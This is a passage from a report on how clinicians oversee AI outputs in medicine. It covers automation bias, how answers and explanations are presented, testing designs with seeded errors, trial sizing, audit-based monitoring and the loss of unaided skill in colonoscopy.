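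*Selective prediction* means showing the AI's answer in some cases and withholding it in others, usually those where its confidence is low. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians handle the withheld cases as well as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested that assumption on verdicts, with 259 American clinicians who decided which of three treatments to give in written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of the three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), which can occur together.

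Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had chosen to withhold. About nine in ten of the withheld scores were wrong. The table covers only decisions about the conditions whose scores were withheld from the second group.

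| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the wrong scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding those scores recovered five of those points. Overtreatment returned to its original level, but undertreatment was as common as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. The researchers point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this illness. They tested each AI group against unaided performance but did not test the two groups against each other, so the five-point recovery is only an estimate.

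Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld score as reassurance. Before continuing, they had to confirm that it meant the AI might or might not have identified the condition. The researchers suspect that some still interpreted it as the absence of a diagnosis. They also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. If a breathless patient has a high score for heart failure and no score shown for pneumonia, the clinician already has one explanation and may stop looking for a second. Clinicians may also be used to reading a blank as a negative finding, because many imaging products mark only abnormalities.

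Experience with decision support tools may help. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in practice, and by two points among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was not designed to compare these groups.

The researchers chose which scores to withhold by checking them against the patients' known diagnoses. A real product has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would hide more correct scores and still show wrong ones with low estimated uncertainty. Clinicians might check those errors less carefully if they knew the software had already removed the doubtful scores.

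A clearer message might reduce the false reassurance. The panel in the invented case could display "Pneumothorax not assessed: please check" instead of a blank. In a draft, the software could leave a field that the radiologist has to complete before signing. Deleting an uncertain sentence would be worse, because it removes a statement she could have checked. The study did not test any of these alternatives.

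### Heat maps and boxes

An explanation is supposed to help clinicians judge whether to trust an answer. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports on a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure with AI verdicts. Half of them also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest radiograph had influenced the AI.

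Clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not restore it. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

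To benefit from that heat map, a clinician had to realise that the diagnosis was based on the highlighted bone and that this was a reason to reject it. A heat map offers fewer clues to ordinary mistakes. In the invented case, the heat map for the false effusion would probably highlight the base of the left lung, where a real effusion would be, so it would look reasonable even though there is no fluid.

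Heat maps may also add little when the AI is usually right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Some favourable studies could not have detected harm. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, participants saw only correct advice.

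Researchers distinguish *local explanations*, which concern the case at hand, from *global explanations*, which concern how the software works in general. In an online experiment, 220 American physicians each read eight chest radiographs with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of them. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the abnormal area, and others saw a global one, a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. They could accept, edit or discard the AI's text, so the experiment combined an editable draft with an accept-or-reject verdict.

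| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians use correct advice, but about three-quarters of the wrong advice led to a wrong diagnosis with either kind of explanation. The small difference in the second row could be due to chance. Physicians also adopted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was correct. A box directs attention to one place and makes the advice quicker to check, but it may also make the advice look as if someone has already checked it. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

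### Boxes and records in lung cancer detection

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of boxes and of keeping the AI's result in the patient's file. The analysis covers five radiologists who read the same 90 chest radiographs in each of four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. A simulated AI labelled each radiograph "normal" or "abnormal". It mislabelled 12, four from patients with lung cancer and eight from patients without it. The table covers those 12.

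| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary CT scans recommended | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The first column shows that the radiologists seldom missed these four cancers without AI, so the wrong labels probably caused most of the later misses. The mammography experiment had no such comparison.

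Boxes were associated with fewer missed cancers, which is odd because the software drew boxes only on radiographs it labelled abnormal, so the four cancers the software missed had none. The researchers suggest that boxes saved radiologists effort on other radiographs and left them more attention for these four. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same images for the fourth time. With four cancers and five radiologists, each session also had only 20 of these readings, so the fall in the miss rate from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three fewer misses.

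Telling radiologists that the AI's result would be deleted reduced unnecessary scans from 86.0% to 80.5%, or by about two in 40 readings. Missed cancers also fell, but that could have been chance. Radiologists may be reluctant to disagree with the AI when a lawyer could later find the disagreement in the file. In the invented case, the radiologist might recommend an ultrasound scan to protect herself, because the score of 0.82 is on record. The experiment could only imitate that pressure, since no patient or court would see the results. It also tested only verdicts, so it does not show whether keeping the AI's original draft makes clinicians less willing to edit it.

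### Scores, lists and written reasoning

The form of the answer can matter as much as any explanation shown with it. In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues compared three kinds of AI output for diagnosing skin lesions: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and pictures of similar lesions. People did better with a probability for each diagnosis than with pictures of similar lesions. Faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

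Similar pictures can still improve diagnosis. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, showing them raised nine readers' average accuracy from 62.2% to 84.9%. The most common diagnosis among the six pictures retrieved for each lesion was correct 89% of the time, so readers who simply adopted it would have done slightly better on average than they did. Similar pictures can therefore work much like a verdict, even when they seem meant for comparison.

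A confidence score helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores and clinicians act on the scores, which the less experienced pathologists in the larynx experiment failed to do. Clinicians may also mistake a score for a probability. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the researchers rescaled the AI's output so that 50 was the cut-off for a positive answer. A score of 70 meant that the AI predicted the disease, not that 70% of patients with that score had it. Withholding doubtful answers led to undertreatment, but the study did not compare this with showing those answers with low scores.

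Language models can also give written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The formats were a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

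| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct AI diagnoses adopted | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong AI diagnoses adopted | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the researchers counted cases with a correct explanation separately from cases with an incorrect one. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

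The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the comparison is with the list of five, but with a single diagnosis, radiologists adopted wrong answers about as often. The advantage over a single diagnosis seems to come from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and from radiologists adopting more of its correct answers. The researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they considered only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although this excluded cases where the format could have made the most difference.

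The result for the list of five is more surprising, because one might expect a choice of diagnoses to make people think more broadly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete, so radiologists are less likely to consider a diagnosis that is not on it. However, the rates for wrong answers come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats, so some of the difference may reflect how tempting the particular errors were.

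### What highlights, links and checklists can reveal in a draft

A draft contains many statements, so a designer has to decide which ones deserve attention. The table shows how each addition could help with the two errors in the radiograph report and with a visit note that leaves out a penicillin allergy. The entries are inferred from how the features work, not measured.

| Addition | False effusion | False "No pneumothorax" | Missing allergy |
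|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting abnormal findings | Draws attention to it | Leaves it plain | Has nothing to highlight |
| Marking uncertain text | Helps if the AI was unsure | Helps if the AI was unsure | Has nothing to mark |
| Linking each sentence to its source | Leads to an area without fluid | Has no particular area to link to | Has no sentence to link from |
| List of source facts missing from the draft | No help | No help, as the AI missed the finding | Helps if the software picks out the allergy |
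| Fixed checklist | Helps if effusions are on it | Helps if pneumothoraces are on it | Helps if allergies are on it |

**Highlighting.** A highlight can only mark words already in the draft, so it cannot reveal an omission. It can make one harder to find by drawing attention elsewhere. In the invented report, the radiologist would see the effusion in colour and "No pneumothorax" in the same plain type as every other normal statement. Acosta and colleagues did not compare highlighted drafts with unhighlighted ones, so their pilot does not show whether highlighting helped.

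**Marking uncertain text.** This could flag "No pneumothorax" if the AI had doubts about it. But marking some sentences implies that the others are safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician catches 50% of the errors in a plain draft. With marks, she catches 80% of the errors in marked sentences but only 25% of the rest. If *m* is the share of all errors that fall in marked sentences, her catch rate becomes:

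**0.8m + 0.25(1 − m)**

This is higher than 50% only if *m* is above about 45%. Software cannot mark omitted text, and omissions were common enough in the audits of AI-written notes described earlier that *m* could be at most 46% in one audit and 14% in another. At these catch rates, marking uncertain text would usually make the clinician miss more errors, unless the software also helped her find omissions. Marking is more promising for imaging drafts, because a missed finding often appears as a false statement that the software can mark.

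**Source links.** Linking each sentence to the relevant part of the transcript or record should make it quicker to check, for example, whether the patient said that the pain started on Tuesday. But the linked passage can mention the right drug and not the dose in the draft, and a clinician who sees a link may not open it. The earlier study of people overseeing AI agents also found that faster checking is not necessarily more accurate.

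Links could also help clinicians catch omissions if the software showed the transcript and marked the passages that no sentence in the draft uses. The penicillin allergy would then be marked. However, much of what people say during a visit does not belong in a note. If most marked passages were small talk, clinicians would probably learn to ignore the marks, as they do with irrelevant drug alerts.

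**Checklists.** Software can reduce that clutter by listing only the important facts that the draft leaves out. Fox and colleagues' best method for an AI checker worked in a similar way, but it flagged only about a quarter of the notes with omissions. If a checklist missed as many, it would be empty for most of those notes, and a clinician could be falsely reassured, as she could be by a withheld score.

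A fixed checklist does not depend on the AI detecting the omission. For patient messages, it could include "Does the patient need to be seen today?", which the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts in Biro's study did not address. For visit notes, it could include "Which allergies did the patient mention?" A question that clinicians must answer from the source is harder to dismiss by habit than a box marked "allergies checked".

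A fixed checklist may also distract clinicians from dangers it does not list. Khoobi's readers looked less at parts of the radiograph that their form did not cover. Seegmiller and colleagues did not test whether their suggested prompts reduce omissions, and Fox and colleagues tested their method only on an AI checker. Either kind of checklist could plausibly help, but a hospital that adds one should not yet assume that clinicians will catch more errors when it decides how much checking they need to do.

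## Testing a design before it goes into use

A hospital can find out whether a checklist or a box on the image helps by giving clinicians AI outputs with known mistakes and counting how many they correct. It has to do this before the design goes into use, because in routine work nobody knows which outputs are wrong. The standard process in *human factors* (also called *usability engineering*), the study of how people use equipment, starts with watching people do the job and ends with testing the final product in realistic conditions.

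### From observation to a full test

The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, sets out this order in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Observers first watch people use an existing product in their own workplace and ask them why they work as they do. In an emergency department, an observer might notice things that a vendor's demonstration is unlikely to reveal, such as that radiologists read only the summary line of a draft, or that phone calls interrupt them between checking and signing.

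The designers then carry out a task analysis, as described earlier, and add the harm that each error could cause. A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) includes the table that the FDA recommends for this analysis. The version below has fewer columns and covers the invented radiograph.

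| Task | Possible error | Potential harm | Critical? | Safeguard | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the findings in the draft | Leaves in the false effusion | Unnecessary ultrasound scan | No | Outline on the image | Seed a false finding |
| Correct every mention | Leaves the effusion in the summary | Contradictory report | No | Automatic consistency check | Seed an error that appears twice |
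| Check what the draft denies | Signs "No pneumothorax" | Untreated collapsed lung | Yes | Question before the draft opens | Seed a missed finding |
| Look beyond the verdict panel | Declines the effusion and stops looking | Untreated collapsed lung | Yes | Question before the panel opens | Seed a missed finding |

Both critical tasks concern the pneumothorax, so a test that seeded only false findings would leave out the more dangerous error.

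The next step is *formative testing*, in which a few clinicians try a mock-up while the design can still change. They can think aloud as they work. A radiologist might mention, for example, that she thought "No pneumothorax" came from the department's normal template, not the AI. The designers could then mark the AI's text and test again. The FDA warns that participants in these tests may be unusually careful or well trained, so a design can look safer than it is.

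The last stage is a *summative test*, which the FDA calls human factors validation. It tests the final design in realistic conditions and includes every critical task, even rare ones. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, none of whom should work for the manufacturer. They should receive the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. Thinking aloud is not acceptable at this stage. This is especially important for AI drafts, because having to talk about each sentence would make a radiologist read sentences they might otherwise skip.

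Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but too few to measure how often users catch an error. If a design fault affects 10% of users, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will encounter it. But if six of the 15 sign a report that omits the pneumothorax, the true share of users who would do so could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

### What the standards and guidelines cover

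The main international standard is IEC 62366-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets out a process for analysing, specifying, developing and evaluating a device's usability as it relates to safety (IEC, 2015). An amendment addressed 22 issues without fundamentally changing the process (IEC, 2020). The committee planned to leave the combined text unchanged until 2026, so a revision may follow.

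The standard covers correct use and mistakes in normal use. Manufacturers can use it to identify risks from abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them. A vendor whose instructions tell clinicians to check every sentence of an AI draft might therefore classify signing without checking as abnormal use and leave it out of the tests. But more than a third of the physicians in Biro's study sent each faulty draft unedited, so a vendor should expect some clinicians to check very little. The FDA recommends evaluating reasonably foreseeable misuse as far as possible.

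In May 2026 the FDA issued further guidance, in force since August, on the human factors evidence that manufacturers submit when they seek permission to sell a device. Depending on the risk, they submit a short summary, a rationale for leaving out test data, or a full report with a validation test. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that detects lesions in the gut, for which a summary is enough if the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface.

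That makes sense for the buttons and labels, which stay the same, but a more accurate algorithm can lower the catch rate because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. FDA's transcript of the presentation (2026) confirms that the categories determine what manufacturers submit, not what they should test. A hospital that receives such an upgrade should ask the vendor for new results with seeded errors or repeat its own test.

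DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, covers the next stage, when a small number of clinicians first use an AI system with real patients. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how often users disagreed with the AI and why, what errors occurred, and how users' performance changed with experience. A buyer can use the checklist to see what a vendor's pilot study leaves out, though it sets no pass mark.

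Researchers should not deliberately introduce errors in live care, and early users need a safeguard against mistakes. In the trial by Bai and colleagues, a senior radiologist reviewed, revised and finalised the junior radiologists' reports before anyone used them to treat patients.

### Measuring catch rates with seeded errors

To measure a catch rate, researchers take cases with a known answer, alter some of the AI's outputs and count how many alterations remain in the signed record. The alterations should resemble mistakes the AI makes in practice. A hospital can collect examples of such mistakes by running the software without showing clinicians the results. Researchers also have to check the unaltered outputs for mistakes. Otherwise, a radiologist who corrects a genuine mistake would appear to have wrongly overridden the AI.

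A clinician who changes "small effusion" to "trace effusion" when there is no effusion has only partly corrected the error, which does not count as catching it. Researchers should therefore record whether the clinician corrected each error, partly corrected it, replaced it with another or left it alone.

Researchers measure wrong overrides using the outputs they left unaltered. With an editable draft, most edits to correct text are probably stylistic, so a reviewer has to identify the ones that made the record wrong. With a verdict panel, researchers also have to read the final report, because a radiologist may reject a correct finding and then dictate it in her own words.

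Seeding many errors saves time but makes readers unusually alert. If half the drafts are wrong, as in the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, a radiologist may realise after a few cases that she has to check everything. The measured catch rate will then be higher than the rate in routine use. But at a realistic error rate, the test takes much longer. At two minutes per case, giving each reader 10 seeded errors takes 20 cases (40 minutes) if half contain an error, 50 cases (100 minutes) if 20% do, and 500 cases (almost 17 hours) if 2% do.

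Researchers can spread the cases over several sessions and compare how often readers catch their first planted error with how often they catch later ones. A rising catch rate would suggest that the test itself has made readers more alert. The instructions should give the same warning about AI mistakes as the real product, and researchers can explain afterwards that they planted the errors.

At least two reviewers should rate how much harm each remaining error could do, without knowing which design produced it. A report's wording can reveal the design, since AI drafts are often longer than dictated reports. Reviewers should therefore see a standard description of each error instead of the report. They can rate the seeded errors before the study begins, so that the results can't influence those ratings. Good blinding is rare in this field. Huang, Zhu and Ni judged 61 of 68 technical validation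 studies of AI-written reports to be at high risk of bias on this point.

### Time, workload and gaze

*Time to signature* runs from opening the case to signing the record, and should include time spent on drafts that the clinician abandons. A shorter time can mean less typing or less checking, so researchers should compare the times for correct outputs and outputs altered to contain errors. If clinicians spend no longer on the altered ones, they are probably not noticing the errors. The FDA treats speed as a measure of success only where it matters clinically, as with a defibrillator.

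The *NASA Task Load Index* (NASA-TLX) is a workload questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those that mattered most to the person. The score should fall if software removes tedious typing, but it could also fall because clinicians have stopped checking the software's output. The performance rating cannot be relied on to reveal this, because a radiologist who has missed a pneumothorax may believe that she did well.

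A test that measures workload should therefore also count errors. In the randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, two products that draft visit notes seemed to reduce clinicians' task load and burnout. But clinicians also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. Those scores reflect only the inaccuracies that clinicians noticed.

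Eye tracking can help show why a radiologist missed an error in an AI draft and whether a reminder to check would help. For example, a draft might say "No pneumothorax" when the image shows one at the top of the right lung. If the radiologist's gaze never reached that area, she probably didn't search it. If her gaze rested on the pneumothorax and she still signed the draft, she either failed to recognise it or deferred to the draft.

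But gaze is only indirect evidence of attention, because people can look at one thing while thinking about another. Readers may also search more thoroughly when they know a camera is recording their eyes. For a visit note, researchers would need to track whether the clinician consulted the transcript, because she can't look at an allergy that the draft omits.

### Why approval does not show safety

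Clinicians' opinions cannot replace these measures, because people cannot report errors they did not notice. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists took an average of 26.25 minutes to interpret a CT scan and write the report without AI, and 13.13 minutes when they could copy and edit the AI's report. They rated the output favourably and said they had missed nothing in their own review of each scan, but they would have said the same if they and the AI had both missed a finding. The researchers acknowledge that diagnostic accuracy and clinical safety need separate evaluation.

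Quality ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts in 24 cases on a scale where 5 out of 10 meant as good as their own writing. The average was 4.86, but the physicians' individual averages ranged from 4.28 to 5.31. The researchers attribute this range to differences in tolerance for AI text, not to errors. Although the physicians rated the drafts close to their own writing and changed only about 8% of the content, they did not report a significant time saving. The researchers suggest this is because they still had to verify everything.

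An average rating can also leave out the worst outputs. Huang, Zhu and Ni found a high or serious risk of bias in how all 68 validation studies handled failed reports. If software produces nothing usable for one patient in 20 and the researchers rate only the other 19 reports, the average will overstate the quality clinicians experience.

### The missing comparison between drafts and verdicts

No published trial appears to have randomised clinicians between an editable draft and an accept-or-reject verdict made from the same AI output, though one may exist because the literature is scattered across many specialties. Two small studies come close to this comparison.

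In the study by Jorg and colleagues, residents saw the AI's marks on the image in every reporting format, so the study in effect compares a verdict alone with a verdict plus a draft. Each resident started with a different format, reported 20 radiographs in each format and never saw the same radiograph twice. Prefilling the template saved time without lowering the ratings of correctness, but the results do not show how many of the AI's 294 findings were wrong or what the residents did with those.

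In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), two radiologists read 10 cases three times. They first dictated a report unaided, then saw a list of the AI's labels, and finally saw its reasoning with an editable report. Reports on abnormal radiographs took about 5.5 minutes unaided and 2.5 minutes with the editable report. The radiologists thought the labels saved almost no time, because they still had to find and describe each abnormality.

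The order was the same for every case, so the radiologists had already read each radiograph twice when they received the draft. They mostly agreed that neither format had biased them towards wrong conclusions, but the researchers did not count errors to check this.

### Designing the trial

A proper trial would randomise readers to report the same radiographs with no AI, with drafts or with verdicts. The draft and verdict groups would receive the same deliberately inserted errors, half false findings and half missed findings. Where the draft says "Small left pleural effusion", the verdict panel would show the label "pleural effusion", and where the draft says "No pneumothorax", it would show nothing. Both groups would see the AI's output at the same point, and either both or neither would see outlines on the image. If only the verdict group had outlines, researchers could not separate the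 effect of the outlines from that of the format.

The main outcome would be the share of seeded errors that remain in the signed reports. The group without AI has no seeded errors to correct, but its reports show how often readers make the same mistakes unaided. If 15% of the group without AI and 40% of the draft group miss the pneumothorax, the draft accounts for about 25 percentage points of the draft group's miss rate.

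Suppose that readers leave 40% of seeded errors uncorrected with one design and 25% with the other. The number of readings of altered outputs needed in each group is:

**n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.325. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 152 readings per group.

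That figure assumes that all the readings are independent, but a careful radiologist will consistently catch more errors than a hurried one, so each reader's results are correlated. If each reader sees 10 altered outputs and the correlation is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many readings, or about 289 readings from 29 readers per group. The table shows how this number changes with the correlation and with the question.

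| What the trial should detect | Relevant outputs per reader | Correlation | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% against 25% of all seeded errors left in | 10 altered | 0.1 | 29 |
| The same difference, with more variation between readers | 10 altered | 0.2 | 43 |
| The same difference among omissions alone | 5 altered | 0.1 | 43 |
| 1% against 3% wrong overrides | 40 correct | 0.1 | About 95 |

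With 29 readers per group, the trial could compare the designs on all seeded errors together, but it would have only about a 64% chance of detecting the same difference among omissions alone. Its chance of detecting a difference in wrong overrides would be lower still, because these are rare and need many more readings. The correlation may be lower for such rare events, which would reduce the number of readers needed. A reliable estimate of wrong overrides is still important because, by the formula for remaining errors, they can outweigh a better catch rate when the AI is accurate.

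Adding readers cannot make up for a narrow choice of errors. If everyone sees the same 10 errors, a single unusually convincing one could determine the result. The researchers could prepare a pool of perhaps 60 errors and give each reader a different 10, with matching sets in the draft and verdict groups.

A *crossover* design, in which each reader uses both formats on different radiographs, would need fewer people because each reader serves as her own comparison. With five seeded errors in each format, about 28 readers could replace the 58 in the draft and verdict groups. But a reader who finds an error in a draft may become suspicious of the verdicts she sees next.

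The pilot by Acosta and colleagues had three readers and 59 readings, about 15 of which involved drafts with seeded errors. The trial would have 290 readings of altered outputs in each of the two AI groups. With only 15 per group, it would be hard to detect even a fall from 40% to 2% in the share of errors that readers left in. Acosta and colleagues call for a large trial with more readers and cases, using real AI drafts.

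If each reader reported 50 radiographs, 10 of them with seeded errors, the error rate would be 20%. The measured catch rates could overstate how often readers would catch errors from a product that is wrong less often. The three groups, with 87 readers in total, would spend 145 hours reporting at two minutes per radiograph. Several hospitals could share this work.

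## Watching use and assigning responsibility

Once a product is in routine use, a hospital can use the software's log to track how clinicians handle its output.

### What each design leaves behind

With an editable draft, the software can keep both the AI's text and the version the clinician signed. Comparing them gives the *edit distance*, the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The log can also show how many drafts clinicians signed unchanged and how long each draft was open. A verdict leaves a simpler record of whether the clinician accepted or overrode it, when, and sometimes why.

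Edit distance measures changes in wording, which can be a poor guide to changes in meaning. In the invented case, replacing "No pneumothorax" with "Small pneumothorax" has an edit distance of one and reverses the most important statement in the report. Replacing "Heart size normal" with "The heart is not enlarged" has a distance of four and makes no difference to the patient.

How long a doctor has a draft open is informative mainly when the time is very short. A doctor who signs a 200-word note three seconds after opening it cannot have read it. If she has it open for four minutes, she may have checked every line or taken a phone call.

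### One override rate, two departments

In this invented example, an AI flags 1,000 scans as positive in each of two departments. In each department, 850 of the flagged patients have the disease and 150 do not. Clinicians override 120 of the flags in each, so both logs show an override rate of 12%.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives overridden | 120 | 60 |
| True disease overridden | 0 | 60 |
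| False positives accepted | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong final answers | 30 | 150 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong overrides, as a share of correct flags | 0% | 7% |

Department B ends up with 150 wrong answers, as many as if its clinicians had accepted every flag. The same log would also fit a department that overrode the flags on 120 patients with disease and accepted all 150 false positives, for a total of 270 wrong answers.

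A hospital has to audit accepted flags as well as overrides, even though there are fewer overrides to check. Auditing only the overrides would distinguish departments A and B, but only because the example states how many flags were false, which a real hospital doesn't know. If an audit found that all 120 overrides were justified, the catch rate would still depend on the 880 accepted flags. It would be 80% if 30 of them were false positives and 30% if 280 were.

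It can audit a random sample instead of every accepted flag. A sample of 200 from each department would contain about seven false positives in department A and about 20 in department B, which is enough to tell the departments apart. A sample of 50 from each would contain about two and five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Drafts signed unchanged

The same problem arises with drafts, because two clinics can sign the same share unchanged but leave different numbers of errors. Suppose that each clinic's log shows 600 of 1,000 drafts signed unchanged, and that 100 of the 1,000 contain a serious error. In the first clinic, 10 of the 600 unchanged drafts contain an error, and clinicians correct 80 of the other 90 errors, so 20 remain. In the second, 60 of the 600 contain an error, and clinicians correct only 20 of the other 40 because most of their edits concern style, so 80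 remain.

An audit of drafts has to include edited ones. In Biro's study, physicians often changed a faulty draft but left the serious error in place, and an edit can also introduce a new mistake.

If a hospital knows the AI's error rate, it can use the logs to calculate the minimum share of AI outputs that clinicians wrongly accepted. If 20% of drafts contain an error and clinicians sign 90% unchanged, they sign at least 10% of all drafts with an error still in them. With the scans, 15% of flags were false and clinicians overrode 12%, so they wrongly accepted at least 3% of all flags. The actual share may be much higher, as in department B.

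### A monitoring routine

The main part of the routine is a random, blinded audit. The hospital sorts scans into four groups, by whether the AI's result was positive or negative and whether the clinician agreed, and draws a random sample from each. An auditor reads each sampled scan without seeing the AI's output or the clinician's decision. For notes and discharge summaries, the auditor lists the important facts from the recording or the full record, then looks for them in the signed text.

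Because the groups differ in size, the hospital has to scale each result up to the full group. Suppose department B audited 60 of its 120 overrides and found 30 wrong, and audited 200 of its 880 accepted flags and found 20 wrong. It would estimate 60 + 88 = 148 wrong answers, close to the true 150.

Auditors should draw their largest sample from scans in which the AI and the clinician both found nothing, because missed disease is rare there and nobody has raised a doubt. If they examine 300 such scans and find no missed disease, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. In a department with 10,000 such scans a year, that would mean 100 patients with missed disease.

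The second part is a sample of readings made without AI. For a random 5% of cases, the software hides the AI's output until the clinician has signed a first reading, then shows it so that the patient still benefits. These first readings show how well clinicians perform unaided. Because the AI has not influenced them, they can also be used to check how often it is wrong.

Follow-up outcomes, such as biopsies, later scans and return visits, can settle cases on which auditors disagree, but they cover few patients. In the embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. A later scan without a clot also does not show that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have worked.

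The hospital should then break the results down by clinician and by time of day. An average can hide one radiologist who accepts everything, or a night shift on which the catch rate halves. Small numbers make individual comparisons unreliable, though, as they did with the embolism alerts. Night patients may also be sicker than day patients, so a fair comparison requires similar cases.

Finally, the hospital should decide before launch which limits will trigger a response. Otherwise, staff can explain away each bad result as it arrives. Logs do not measure correctness, so an unusual log should lead to an audit, and an audit that finds problems should lead to a design change. The limits below are examples.

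| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly override rate, normally 12% of 250 flags | Outside 8% to 16% | Audit extra cases from that month |
| Long drafts signed within ten seconds | More than 5% of them | Audit those drafts and watch how clinicians work |
| Catch rate for serious errors in the audit | Below 60% | Change the design, for example by asking for a finding before the draft opens |
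| Wrong overrides in the audit | As many as the errors caught | Change the evidence shown beside the verdict |
| New version of the AI | Every time | Repeat the test with seeded errors |

The range in the first row is what chance alone would produce in about 95% of months. A limit on the override rate should not become a target for individual clinicians, who could meet it by clicking without reviewing the AI's output.

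### Loss of unaided skill

Readings without AI also matter because clinicians may get worse at working unaided. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

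They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall persisted after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

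The study was not randomised, and the periods differed in more than the doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

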